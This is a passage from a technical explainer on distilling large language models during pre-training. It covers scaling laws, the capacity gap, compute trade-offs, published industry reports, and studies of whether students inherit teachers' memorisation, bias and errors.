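Distillation therefore lowers the predicted loss from 2.51 to 2.42. One of the paper's runs with models of these sizes also ended at 2.42. The formula generally fits the observed losses to within about 1%, or about 0.02 here.

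The formula wrongly implies that a student can never beat its teacher, because all three factors are positive. Busbridge and colleagues observed students that did. Their theoretical explanation covers only the long run. A student larger than its teacher can represent everything the teacher does, so with enough teacher-labelled text it ends up copying the teacher and loses its advantage. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reaches a similar result for linear models, where a student improves on its teacher only if the amount of teacher-labelled data is within a certain range.

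### Only the teacher's loss appears

The formula includes the teacher's loss but not its size or number of training tokens. The second family of runs supports this choice. When the student's loss is plotted against the teacher's size, each compute budget has a separate curve, but when it is plotted against the teacher's loss, the points fall on one smooth curve. A small teacher trained for longer and a large one trained for less time are interchangeable if their losses are equal.

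That holds for loss on text like the training text. Lu and Liu found that it fails elsewhere. Three of their teachers had nearly the same perplexity, and pure distillation from each gave the same 1.7-billion-parameter student these gains over ordinary training:

| Teacher | Teacher's perplexity | In-domain perplexity | Out-of-domain perplexity | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, 300 billion tokens | 10.2 | +1.6% | +4.9% | +3.6% |
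| 3.8B, 50 billion tokens | 10.3 | +0.9% | +2.9% | +1.9% |
| 8.0B, 30 billion tokens | 10.0 | +1.4% | +0.8% | +1.0% |

The in-domain gains are similar, but the out-of-domain gains differ by a factor of six and are larger for teachers trained on more text. Lu and Liu suggest that longer training gives a teacher broader coverage. A developer choosing between two teachers with the same loss should therefore probably take the one trained on more text, which is also smaller and cheaper to run.

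### The capacity gap

The capacity gap enters because L_T pulls the formula in two directions. A better teacher lowers the first term, but it also widens the gap between teacher and student. Past some point the gap widens faster than the teacher improves. These are the predictions for a 198-million-parameter student, worked out from the published coefficients, with every teacher trained on 20 tokens per parameter:

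| Teacher | Teacher's loss | Student after 128 billion tokens | Student after 512 billion tokens | Student with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.48 | 2.44 | 2.38 |
| 546 million | 2.51 | 2.54 | 2.53 | 2.52 |
| 1.82 billion | 2.25 | 2.45 | 2.42 | 2.38 |
| 7.75 billion | 2.00 | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.41 |

The middle teacher is the best of the three throughout. The differences between the two stronger teachers are about the size of the formula's error, but the reversal also appeared directly in the training runs.

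They offer a simple mathematical model of why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. Suppose the true function is a sum of four components, each with a coefficient of 1, and regularisation keeps the sum of a model's squared coefficients at or below 1. A weak teacher that has learned only the first component can give it the full coefficient of 1. A stronger teacher that has learned all four can give each only 0.5 under the same limit. The stronger teacher is closer to the true function overall, but a student that can represent only the first component learns the correct coefficient of 1 from the weak teacher and 0.5 from the stronger one.

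Small neural networks behaved the same way on an artificial puzzle with easy and hard cases. Widening the teacher helped a student up to a point and then hurt it, and training a wide teacher on more data had a similar effect. In the language models, students with 198 million parameters had the most trouble matching the teacher's most confident predictions.

The capacity gap can't continue all the way to a perfect teacher, though. If a teacher gave every token its true probability, the distillation loss would equal the language-modelling loss on average, with less noise, so a student could hardly do worse with it than with plain text. But the fitted formula predicts a loss of about 3.2 for the 198-million-parameter student with such a teacher, compared with 2.44 for ordinary training on 512 billion tokens. The formula must break down for teachers much better than those in the study. The mathematical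 model is consistent with this, since a teacher with an unlimited budget would give every component its correct coefficient. The gap seems to come from the particular errors strong teachers still make, or from the student's difficulty in learning from such teachers in a limited run.

Earlier work described the capacity gap in terms of model size. In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) distilled models of under 3 billion parameters and found that the best teacher's size grows in proportion to the student's. Busbridge and colleagues treat this finding as a special case of their law that holds when every teacher is trained for the compute-optimal amount. Rules based on size alone, such as Peng and colleagues' estimate that a student needs a tenth of its teacher's parameters, will be wrong for teachers trained for an unusually short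 or long time.

The best teacher also depends on how long the student trains. Busbridge and colleagues found that, for a student of a given size, the ideal teacher's loss falls slightly as the student sees more text. This is consistent with Google's report that Gemma students did better with a larger teacher in longer runs. The law may not apply to post-training distillation. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) cites reports of a capacity gap there too, but argues that analyses of soft labels don't directly apply.

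### Who pays for the teacher

So far the comparison has ignored the teacher's compute. Busbridge and colleagues considered four scenarios, which differ in whether the developer counts the compute for training the teacher and for running it over the student's training text.

The pair from the worked example shows how much this matters. Distillation gives the 546-million-parameter student a loss of 2.42. The table shows how well it would do if the developer spent the same total compute on ordinary training instead, by the usual rule of thumb for estimating compute (the paper uses a more exact count):

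| Teacher costs counted | Total compute, as a multiple of the student's own training | Tokens of ordinary training for the same compute | Loss from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10.9 billion | 2.51 |
| Running the teacher | 2.1 | 23 billion | 2.43 |
| Training the teacher | 12.1 | 132 billion | 2.31 |
| Both | 13.2 | 144 billion | 2.30 |

Distillation clearly beats ordinary pre-training when the compute budget excludes the teacher, roughly matches it when the budget includes running the teacher, and does much worse when the budget includes training the teacher. This teacher may not be the best choice in every scenario, so the researchers used numerical optimisation to find the best teacher and the best division of compute for each.

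A developer can leave the teacher out of the compute budget if the teacher and its stored logits already exist, or if the compute they require can be spread over many students. All the compute then goes into the student, and the developer only has to choose a teacher with the right loss. In this case, distillation beats ordinary training up to a compute budget that grows with the student's size, after which the two give the same result.

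**When the compute budget includes running the teacher**, the pattern is the same, but large teachers now use a lot of that budget. The ideal teacher is as small as possible for its loss, which means training it for a very long time. The optimiser set the teacher's training to the maximum allowed, 10^17 tokens, which is far more text than anyone has. As the budget grows, a larger share of it should go to running the teacher.

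**Counting the teacher's training.** When the compute budget includes training the teacher but not running it, ordinary pre-training beats distillation until the two methods converge at very large budgets. The teacher should be trained compute-optimally, since the compute needed to run it doesn't count. Its share of the budget falls as the budget grows, because a long student run needs more extra compute than a slightly better teacher does.

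**Training a teacher for one student.** Distillation compares worst with ordinary training when a developer trains a teacher for one student and then discards it. Ordinary training again performs better until the two methods converge. For students under about 3 billion parameters, the best distillation plan at small compute budgets uses most of the compute to train the teacher. At very large budgets, it divides nearly all of the compute evenly between training the student and running the teacher, which should be only slightly larger than the student.

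One passage in the paper's appendix seems to contradict the last result. It describes distilling a 500-million-parameter student with about three quarters of the compute of ordinary pre-training, and a 10-billion-parameter one with about half, including the compute to train and run the teacher. These savings probably apply to a scenario where the compute to train the teacher isn't counted.

The single-student result makes sense because the teacher has to learn from text too, and the compute spent on it could have trained the student on more text directly, as in the last two rows of the table. If students of this size shared the same stored logits, the example pair would start to save compute at around ten students. The teacher may also be worth training as a product in its own right, as is usual for a company that sells a large model and wants smaller versions of it.

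### Why ordinary training catches up

Distillation changes how a student learns, but not which functions a network of its size can represent. Ordinary training fits the student to the distribution of real text and, with unlimited text, should find the best of those functions. Pure distillation fits the student to the teacher's distribution. With more text, the noise that distillation reduces fades even without distillation, but a distilled student still has the teacher's bias.

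The last column of the capacity-gap table shows this for the 198-million-parameter student. With unlimited text, only the well-chosen teacher brings it to 2.38, the same as ordinary training. The weak teacher leaves it at 2.52 and the strong one at 2.41. Busbridge and colleagues checked numerically that the law's limit under the ideal teacher agrees with the ordinary limit for students of 100 million to 100 billion parameters. They hadn't built this agreement into the formula, so it is some evidence that the formula gives sensible results far outside the data.

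Peng and colleagues found that distillation still helped after 500 billion tokens, as the law predicts. For a 1.9-billion-parameter student with an ideal teacher, the law's coefficients give a loss of 2.07 at that point, against 2.08 for ordinary training, and ordinary training overtakes distillation at around 3 trillion tokens. This crossing point is very uncertain because the two predicted losses differ by less than the formula's 1% error. Larger students should benefit for longer, and Peng and colleagues' 3.8-billion-parameter student did gain more than their 1.9-billion-parameter one.

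The choice of measure also matters. Peng and colleagues reported test scores after instruction training, while the law predicts loss. Distillation can stop helping by one measure and still help by another, as it did for Anshumann and colleagues' 300-million-parameter students.

A more serious exception arises when text is scarce, because the law assumes that a developer with more compute can always give the student more text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the corpus was small and fixed, and distilling a model into a fresh copy beat ordinary training. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) likewise treats distillation as one way to use extra compute to get more from a fixed corpus, alongside repeating or paraphrasing the text. Training a teacher for a single student can make sense in this situation, because ordinary training has no new text left on which to use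 the compute.

Scarce data may also explain why Apple's results conflict with research on image classifiers, in which students kept benefiting from very long distillation. Those students trained on the same images many times, while Apple's trained mostly on new text. Busbridge and colleagues list this among several differences but don't claim to know which one is responsible.

A developer can also avoid the teacher's limit by changing α during training. Busbridge and colleagues suggest starting with distillation and switching to ordinary training later. Rawat and colleagues had already tried this with a weak teacher, and it gave them their best student.

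### Pure distillation or a mixture

Busbridge and colleagues used pure distillation (α = 1) throughout to separate the teacher's effect from that of the text. They tested this choice on students of 198 million to 2.72 billion parameters. The loss hardly changed for α above 0.5, and a lower value was better only when the teacher was particularly weak. They recommend pure distillation as a reliable default. Lu and Liu, however, found that some mixture beat pure distillation with almost every teacher.

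Much of this disagreement disappears when the results are in the same units. A 1% difference in perplexity is about 0.01 in loss. With Lu and Liu's 8.0B teachers trained on at least 50 billion tokens, pure distillation gave an in-domain perplexity 0.1% to 0.9% higher than the best mixture, a difference of less than 0.01 in loss. Busbridge and colleagues would count that as no difference. With the twin teacher, which was no better than the student, the perplexity was 6.9% higher. So both studies support pure distillation from a strong teacher and a mixture with a weak one, at least for loss. Mixtures have a larger advantage in Lu and Liu's benchmark scores, though choosing the best of six α values probably inflates it.

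Another possible reason that Peng and colleagues found an α of 0.9 best is that they stored only the teacher's most likely tokens, whereas Busbridge and colleagues normally used the full distribution. When Busbridge and colleagues kept only the top 128 tokens under pure distillation, the loss rose by 0.11. Lowering α to 0.7 brought it back to within 0.01 of the loss with the full distribution. The training text still contains the unlikely tokens that truncation removes, so a developer using truncated logits needs some language-modelling loss even if the teacher is excellent. Without it, longer training can make the student more overconfident, as Busbridge and colleagues found in students trained only on the teacher's top choice.

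Since the mixture formula makes inherited errors proportional to α, a developer could reduce them considerably, with little increase in loss, by lowering α within the flat region above 0.5. This is still a prediction, because the Apple team didn't measure particular errors.

### Later studies and what the law leaves out

Later scaling studies have mostly examined other kinds of distillation. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures how much capability passes from teacher to student, and how fast. It tests its laws by leaving out one model size at a time and predicting the result. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) removes half of a teacher's parameters and trains the pruned model as the student for a particular task. The student's size limited how much of the lost performance it could recover. Neither study trains a student from random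 weights. Song and Zheng caution that Apple's relationships concern pre-training on existing text.

All the models in Apple's study share one design and were trained on English web text, and the longest runs repeated some of it. Scores on standard English tests followed the loss closely, but most models scored near chance on MMLU and GSM8K, so the study provides little evidence about how distillation affects reasoning. The formula's coefficients are specific to this corpus and these models, so a developer with different data would have to fit them again, though the formula's general shape may carry over.

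Loss is also an average over all text, so two students with the same loss can inherit quite different mistakes. In their impact statement, Busbridge and colleagues write that a student will inherit its teacher's bias even if its training text is unbiased. The mixture formula predicts this for pure distillation, where the text supplies contexts but no targets. They report no test of the claim, although their hundreds of matched students and teachers would have been well suited to one.

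## Published reports on released models

Distillation is most useful to a company that already has a strong large model to use as the teacher. Google, Meta, Apple and NVIDIA all have such a model, and all four have released models that they distilled during pre-training. Google doesn't name its teachers, and about half of the companies' published accounts give no figure for the gain from distillation.

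| Student | Teacher | Training target | Training tokens | Published gain over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple on-device model, about 3B (2024) | Not named | 90% teacher's top token, 10% actual next token | 6.3 trillion | About 5% on MMLU, 3% on GSM8K |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B (2024) | Not named; probably Gemma 2 27B for the 9B | Teacher's probabilities | 2 and 8 trillion | 7.4 points, in a shorter test run |
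| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Logits from both; combination not disclosed | Up to 9 trillion | Not disclosed |
| Minitron, 8B and 4B (2024) | Mistral NeMo 12B; Llama 3.1 8B | Teacher's probabilities | 380 and 94 billion | Up to 16% on MMLU, for earlier Minitron models |
| Gemma 3, 1B to 27B (2025) | Not disclosed | 256 sampled tokens per position | 2 to 14 trillion | Not disclosed |
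| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | Llama 4 Behemoth | Teacher's probabilities and text, in changing shares | About 22 trillion | "Substantial", no figure |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller (2025) | Not disclosed | k tokens per position; k not disclosed | Not disclosed | "Significant", no figure |
| MobileLLM-Pro, 1B (2025) | Llama 4 Scout | Teacher's full distribution | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 points |
| Gemma 4, 2.3B to 31B (2026) | Report doesn't mention distillation | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

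### Google's models

*Gemma 2* reports the largest published gain. Google's team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens twice, once on text alone and once with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher raised the average on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7, about twice the best gain in Peng and colleagues' runs. The comparison matches the number of tokens but leaves out the compute for running the teacher. By the usual rule of thumb, training on a distilled token takes about 2.2 times as much compute as training on an ordinary one.

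Distillation from the same teacher also lowered the perplexity of three smaller students, from 23 to 21 at 200 million parameters, from 19 to 17 at 400 million and from 17 to 15 at 1 billion. Each drop corresponds to a reduction of roughly 0.1 in loss. The smallest student had less than 3% of its teacher's parameters, far below the one-tenth that Peng and colleagues estimated a student needs. Google's loss formula covers the whole vocabulary, so this result fits Anshumann and colleagues' suspicion that truncation, rather than the teacher's size, held back Peng and colleagues' smallest students.

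Google didn't publish an undistilled version of either released model. It reports that Gemma 2's 2B model averages 50.0 on eight benchmarks, against 44.0 for the first Gemma 2B, which trained on more text. But the architecture also changed between the two generations, so distillation may not explain the whole gain. The released 2B model trained for four times as long as the one in the test run, and Busbridge and colleagues' scaling law predicts that distillation's advantage shrinks over a run that long.

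Google distilled every size of Gemma 3, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* doesn't name the teacher for that model, which was presumably a stronger model. It may have been a Gemini model, since Gemma 3 uses the Gemini 2.0 tokenizer.

At each position, Google samples 256 tokens, with more probable tokens more likely to be drawn. It sets the targets for all other tokens to zero and rescales the sampled tokens' probabilities to add up to 1. Google's wording suggests that the sampled tokens keep the teacher's probabilities before this rescaling. Anshumann and colleagues instead set each token's target to its share of the draws, and this difference affects rare tokens.

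In the Canberra example, if the 0.02 for "other" is spread evenly over 2,000 tokens, each has a probability of 0.00001, and about five of them come up in 256 independent draws. If each is weighted by its share of the draws, together they get about 5/256, or the correct 0.02. If each keeps its own probability, together they get only 0.00005, and Sydney rises from 0.50 to 0.51. Using the tokens' own probabilities therefore causes the same kind of bias as truncation, but a much weaker one than keeping only the top two tokens, which raises Sydney to 0.56.

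Google also uses distillation for larger commercial models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes training Flash and smaller models on a "k-sparse" version of the teacher's distribution, which keeps k tokens at each position and increases the storage needed by a factor of k. It does not give the value of k or explain how Google chooses the tokens. Both details matter because keeping too few top tokens is harmful, according to *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), which cites NVIDIA's Minitron work and that of Anshumann and colleagues as evidence.

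The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the pre-training only as similar to Gemma 3's. Google probably distilled these models too, but the report gives even less information than Gemma 3's did about whose errors they might have inherited.

### Pruning before distilling

Meta, NVIDIA and Apple have all made small models by pruning a larger one and then training what remains by distillation. Width pruning removes parts of layers, such as neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers. These layers pass their input through one matrix, then a simple function, then a second matrix, and each number between the two matrices is a neuron. Removing a neuron deletes one row of the first matrix and one column of the second, and leaves the other weights unchanged. Depth pruning removes whole layers. After either kind of pruning, the model predicts text badly until further training repairs it.

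NVIDIA recommends the following procedure, based on its experience with Minitron:

1. Start from the available model closest to the target size.
2. Estimate the importance of each part once. Repeating the estimate as parts come out brought no benefit.
3. Prune width in preference to depth, at least for models of up to 15 billion parameters.
4. Retrain with the distillation loss alone. If pruning removed many layers, match the teacher's internal states and embeddings as well as its logits.

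NVIDIA used pruning and distillation to shrink other companies' models, cutting Mistral NeMo from 12 to 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 from 8 to 4 billion. It later used the same method to cut its own Nemotron Nano 2 from 12 to 9 billion. For the first Minitron models, NVIDIA reported MMLU scores up to 16% higher than those of models trained from scratch, with up to 40 times fewer training tokens per model. Those figures reflect pruning and distillation together, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from training on the teacher's probabilities.

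Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) describes a similar method for the 1B and 3B models. Meta pruned both from Llama 3.1 8B in a single step, then trained them with logits from the 8B and 70B models as targets. The model card, which NVIDIA reproduces, lists up to 9 trillion training tokens, far more than Minitron used.

Apple's 2024 report on its foundation models measures the effects of pruning and distillation separately. Starting from a 6.4-billion-parameter model pruned to about 3 billion, rather than from random weights, improved benchmark results by 0–2%. Adding distillation raised MMLU by about 5% and GSM8K by about 3%. Apple used hard labels, giving a weight of 0.9 to the teacher's most likely token and 0.1 to the actual next token. This target is risky when the teacher is wrong. In the Canberra example, it assigns 0.90 to Sydney and 0.10 to Canberra, whereas applying the same weights to the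 teacher's full probabilities and the actual next token leaves Canberra slightly ahead.

A pruned student can also inherit faults through its weights. A model pruned from Llama 3.1 8B starts distillation with many of that model's weights, and probably many of its misconceptions. A mistake that both models make therefore wouldn't show that the student learned it from the teacher's logits. To find out whether it did, a developer would have to retrain the same pruned model with and without a teacher and compare the mistakes.

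### Llama 4 and a teacher still in training

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes a different way to save compute, which Meta calls codistillation. Maverick, which uses 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, was distilled from Behemoth, which uses 288 billion of nearly 2 trillion. Maverick was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, according to Meta's model card, and running Behemoth over all of them would have taken a great deal of compute. For most of the text, Meta appears to have reused the predictions Behemoth made during its own pre-training. It ran Behemoth separately only on text added for Maverick.

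If so, Maverick learned partly from what Peng and colleagues call online logits. In their experiments, students trained on online logits did worse than students trained the ordinary way, unless α was very low. Meta's loss function changes the balance between the teacher's probabilities and the text during training, which could limit the harm from Behemoth's early errors. Meta hasn't published the schedule, so outsiders can't tell whether it limits that harm.

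In its summary, Meta also credits distillation from Behemoth for the smaller Llama 4 Scout, although its detailed account mentions only Maverick. Scout was later used as the teacher for MobileLLM-Pro. Under the mixture formula, if the first student trains with a mixing weight of α₁ and the second with α₂ on similar text, the second inherits a fraction α₁α₂ of the original teacher's errors. With a weight of 0.9 at both steps, it inherits 81% of them, so an extra generation removes few of the errors.

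### MobileLLM-Pro

*MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (Huber, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest accounts of distillation into a student that starts from random weights. The student has 1.08 billion parameters and learned, using forward KL, from the probabilities that its teacher, Scout, gave to all 202,048 tokens in the vocabulary. It averaged 53.74 on the pre-training benchmarks, compared with 49.31 for the model trained without distillation.

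The researchers describe this as a comparison at equal compute, with fewer steps for the distilled model, but the two models may have trained on equal amounts of text instead. The report gives the same scores elsewhere, 49.31 for an ordinary run on 1.4 trillion tokens and 53.74 for the distilled model at the end of its first phase, which also lasted 1.4 trillion tokens. Scout uses 17 billion parameters per token, so by the rule of thumb a distilled token takes about six times as much compute as an ordinary one, and with equal text the gain took about six times the compute. The result would be impressive at equal compute, because the distilled student could have seen only about a sixth as much text.

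In a second result, the student seems to have learned a skill from its teacher through text that doesn't demonstrate it. After the first phase, the student could find a fact hidden in a long document only 6.7% of the time. The researchers then extended its context to 128,000 tokens and distilled it on 20 billion more tokens of the same mostly short documents, packed together. Its score rose to 99.78%, while its average on the other benchmarks barely changed. Training on long documents instead gave a score of 80.22% and lowered the average by almost 6 points.

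There is reason to doubt Huber and colleagues' belief that Scout's probabilities carry information about long distances even when the documents are short. Their masking prevents the model from attending across document boundaries, and the position encoding they describe depends on the distance between tokens, not their place in the sequence. The model should therefore process a short document in much the same way at the end of a long sequence as at the beginning. A simpler possible explanation is that the student was limited to 2,048 tokens in its first phase of training and could process longer documents whole in the second. The study lacks a control student trained with the same extended context and the same text but no teacher.

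Distillation also helps when developers compress a finished model to 4-bit numbers. Huber and colleagues used the full-precision model as the teacher for its compressed version, which raised the average score from 58.61 to 61.04. Google did something similar with Gemma 3. In both cases the student starts from the teacher's weights, so it should already have most of the teacher's faults. The goal is to copy the teacher as closely as possible.

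### A contrary result

In 2024, Liu and colleagues at Meta tried distilling Llama 2 7B into students of 125 and 350 million parameters for *MobileLLM*, a study of models small enough for phones. Accuracy was similar to or lower than with ordinary training, and training took 2.6 to 3.2 times as long, so the team trained its released models on text alone.

Liu and colleagues' students were tiny compared with the teacher, which fits Peng and colleagues' finding that distillation makes the smallest students worse. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Google's 200-million-parameter student improved with a teacher as large as Liu and colleagues' teacher. Google measured perplexity, while Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on benchmarks, and several studies have found that the two don't always improve together. The teachers and training texts also differed. The safest reading is that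 a student small enough to run on a phone may gain nothing from a large teacher, and that a developer has to test its own combination of teacher, student and training text.

### Safety comparisons

*Gemma 2* comes closest to comparing a distilled model's behaviour with its teacher's. The report doesn't name the 27B model as the 9B model's teacher, but it describes the test run as imitating "our target distillation from 27B to 9B". These are some of the results for the finished chat models:

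| Test | Gemma 1.1 7B | Gemma 2 2B, distilled | Gemma 2 9B, distilled | Gemma 2 27B, not distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 49.7 | 37.7 | 37.5 | 36.7 |
| Winogender (gender and occupations) | 57.6 | 52.9 | 79.2 | 77.2 |
| ToxiGen (average toxicity) | 38.8 | 48.3 | 39.3 | 38.4 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 45.3 | 43.7 | 50.3 | 51.6 |
| Safety rating against GPT-4o | 42.8% | 57.5% | 57.8% | 55.0% |

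Gemma 2 9B scores much closer to Gemma 2 27B than to the older 7B model on every test except ToxiGen, where all three score similarly. Inheritance from a teacher would produce this pattern, but so would the new training data and chat training that the two Gemma 2 models share. Any inheritance could also have happened during chat training instead of pre-training, because both used a teacher. An undistilled 9B model with the same chat training would help settle this, but Google didn't publish one.

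A student can also behave worse than a larger model in the same family. The 2B model's toxicity score is 10 points higher than the 27B model's, and its Winogender score is 24 points lower. These gaps limit a rule of thumb in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, that thorough tests of a more capable model often provide enough assurance about less capable ones. The rule makes sense for dangerous abilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons, which a smaller model is less likely to have, but it is much less reliable for bias and toxicity.

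Other developers compare new models with earlier ones. Meta reports that Llama 4 refuses fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, but gives no figure for Behemoth. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* compares Gemma 4's safety with that of earlier Gemma models.

The reports on Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and MobileLLM-Pro contain no audit of inherited faults, and neither do Meta's announcements of Llama 3.2 and Llama 4. Such an audit would list the teacher's known faults and check whether the student has them more often than an undistilled model does. The closest thing is developers' work to stop a model from misidentifying itself. Google filters examples of this out of its chat data, and Huber and colleagues accepted some loss of benchmark performance in a final stage that taught MobileLLM-Pro safety and its own identity.

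### Shared mistakes between released models

Outside researchers can check whether released models make the same mistakes, although they can't repeat these training runs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compares the errors of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did highly accurate models from different companies.

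Goel and colleagues found a similar trend the same year in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, even on a measure that corrects for how often two accurate models agree simply because both are usually right.

Neither study shows that distillation caused the similarity. Two models may give the same wrong answer because they trained on the same web pages, or because their developers fine-tuned them on answers from the same chatbot. Sometimes the test's answer key is wrong, and the best models agree on the right answer. Comparing models within one company doesn't solve the problem, because the teacher and student usually share much of their data, their tokenizer and their chat training.

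A fair test of whether a teacher's errors carry over needs two models that differ only in whether they were trained with a teacher. If the distilled model repeated 60% of the teacher's wrong answers and the model trained without a teacher repeated 50%, distillation could explain only the 10-point difference. A third model trained with a new random seed would show how much of that difference was chance. Google and Meta have trained such pairs to measure the gain from distillation, but published only their average scores and perplexities.

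## Measurements of inherited memorisation, bias and mistakes

To find out whether a fault passed from teacher to student, researchers need a baseline model of the student's size, trained on the same text without the teacher. If the baseline has the fault too, the student may have got it from the text or from being small. Several groups have made this comparison for faults that teachers picked up in ordinary training. Most of the student models were already pre-trained before distillation, so the results apply only indirectly to pre-training distillation.

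### Memorised text

Language models can recite some of their training text word for word, which is a problem if the text is private or under copyright. Large models do this more than small ones, so a large teacher could in principle pass memorised text on to a small student. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, using a family of open models called Pythia. To make the teacher, they trained the 12-billion-parameter base model further on a million passages of web text. They then trained two copies of the 1.4-billion-parameter base model on the same passages, a baseline that learned from the text alone and a student that learned by pure distillation at a temperature of 2.

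The researchers gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and let it continue with its most likely tokens. They counted the passage as memorised if the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. They repeated the experiment with other text and with two other open model families:

| Models and text | Teacher | Baseline | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, web text | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
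| Pythia, Wikipedia | 1.75% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| Pythia, synthetic text | 0.05% | 0.0091% | 0.0012% |
| OLMo-2, web text | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| Qwen-3, web text | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% |

The student memorised less than half as much as the baseline in every row. Looser and stricter tests gave similar results. When the researchers required 100 matching tokens after a 100-token prompt, the Pythia baseline reproduced 630 passages and the student 316.

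The student also predicted new text slightly better than the baseline. The paper's summary states that the student gained 78% of the teacher's advantage on new text, but that figure holds only for the OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models. The Pythia student closed about a fifth of the perplexity gap between the baseline and the teacher on web text.

Comparing the Pythia student only with its teacher would overstate how much memorisation it inherited. The student memorised 706 passages, and the teacher had memorised 694 (98%) of them. But the baseline, which never learned from the teacher, had memorised 676 of the same passages. These are mostly repetitive, predictable passages that models in the same family tend to memorise anyway.

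The student memorised only 18 (0.9%) of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline hadn't. Some of those 18 may be due to chance, since another baseline with a new random seed would probably memorise a few of them too. The researchers reduced this problem by pooling three baseline runs.

Inherited passages made up a larger share of what the other students memorised: 9% for Pythia on Wikipedia, 13% for OLMo-2 and 27% for Qwen-3. The Qwen-3 student inherited roughly 700 passages. Its teacher had memorised at least 26,000 passages that the baseline hadn't, so this was only 2–3% of them.

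### A test late in pre-training

An appendix to the same paper describes an experiment closer to pre-training distillation, though the student didn't start from random weights. Borkar and colleagues took a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from step 115,000 of its original pre-training and trained it by distillation on the roughly one million passages that all the Pythia models saw over the next thousand steps. The teacher was the 12-billion-parameter model at step 116,000, and the baseline was the ordinary 2.8-billion-parameter model at the same step.

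The teacher had memorised 1.57% of the passages, the baseline 0.27% and the student 0.06%, even though the student went through the passages five times. Of the 638 passages the student had memorised, 361 were also memorised by both other models, 92 by neither and 185 by only one. The student therefore inherited at most 185 of the 14,016 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline hadn't, or 1.3%.

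This is good evidence that distillation late in pre-training passes on little verbatim text. It doesn't show what happens when distillation starts at the first step, because this student had already learned most of what it knew from text alone.

### Why soft labels might suppress memorisation

To explain the reduction, Borkar and colleagues examined 696 passages that the teacher and baseline had memorised but the student hadn't. The teacher and baseline both gave the right tokens high probability, but the teacher's entropy was low while the baseline's was higher, which suggests the baseline was less certain. The researchers call this forced memorisation, meaning that the small model can't predict the passage from general patterns, but the language-modelling loss keeps pushing it toward the exact tokens. They argue that distillation lets the student stay uncertain instead.

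This explanation is incomplete. If the teacher gives the right token a probability of 0.99, its soft label is almost the same as a hard label and produces almost the same gradient. The temperature probably accounts for part of the difference. If the teacher spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over 100 other tokens, raising the temperature to 2 lowers the target for the right token from 0.99 to about 0.50, and much of a small student's training then goes towards matching the other 100. The researchers found that higher temperatures reduced memorisation. Peng and colleagues, Lu and Liu, and Busbridge and colleagues mostly distilled at a temperature of 1, where the reduction may be smaller.

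Borkar and colleagues also trained a student on hard labels. They gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage, had it write the rest, and fine-tuned the 1.4-billion-parameter student on the results. This student memorised 0.07% of the original passages, the same as the student trained on probabilities. But it inherited more than 50 of the 1,955 passages that only the teacher had memorised, whereas the student trained on probabilities inherited 18. The paper gives the ratio as 2.7.

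The low overall rate is hard to explain by soft labels, since this student had none. One reason is that the student rarely saw the original text, because the teacher's continuation matched it only for the roughly 3,300 passages the teacher could recite. That can't be the whole reason, because the student memorised only 673 of the 1,372 passages that both the teacher and the baseline could recite, even though it trained on the same 50 tokens as the baseline for each of them. Some of this difference may come from pooling three runs for the baseline.

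The researchers then removed the 706 memorised passages from the training text and distilled a new student from the same teacher. The new student memorised only four passages, although the teacher could still recite nearly all of those removed. A student therefore seems to need the passage itself in its training text, and doesn't learn it from the teacher's probabilities on other text.

A developer could remove such passages in advance, because a simple classifier can find them from how well the text compresses and how well the teacher predicts it. The researchers tested the classifier on a sample in which a quarter of the passages were memorised. At the same error rate, it would also flag about 2,000 harmless passages in the full million, a small loss.

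A model can leak training data without reciting it verbatim. Membership inference attacks try to work out whether a particular text was in the training set. Borkar and colleagues note that earlier work found lower temperatures safer against these attacks, the opposite of their own result for recitation.

### Translation students that memorise more

Results from machine translation are less reassuring. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained large teachers on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs for each of five language directions. The teachers then produced new translations of all the source sentences. Smaller students trained on these translations, and baselines of the same size as the students trained on the original translations.

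The students translated better than the baselines. They also reproduced 3.4% more of the original translations word for word, although on average the teachers had passed on only 18.4% of those translations unchanged.

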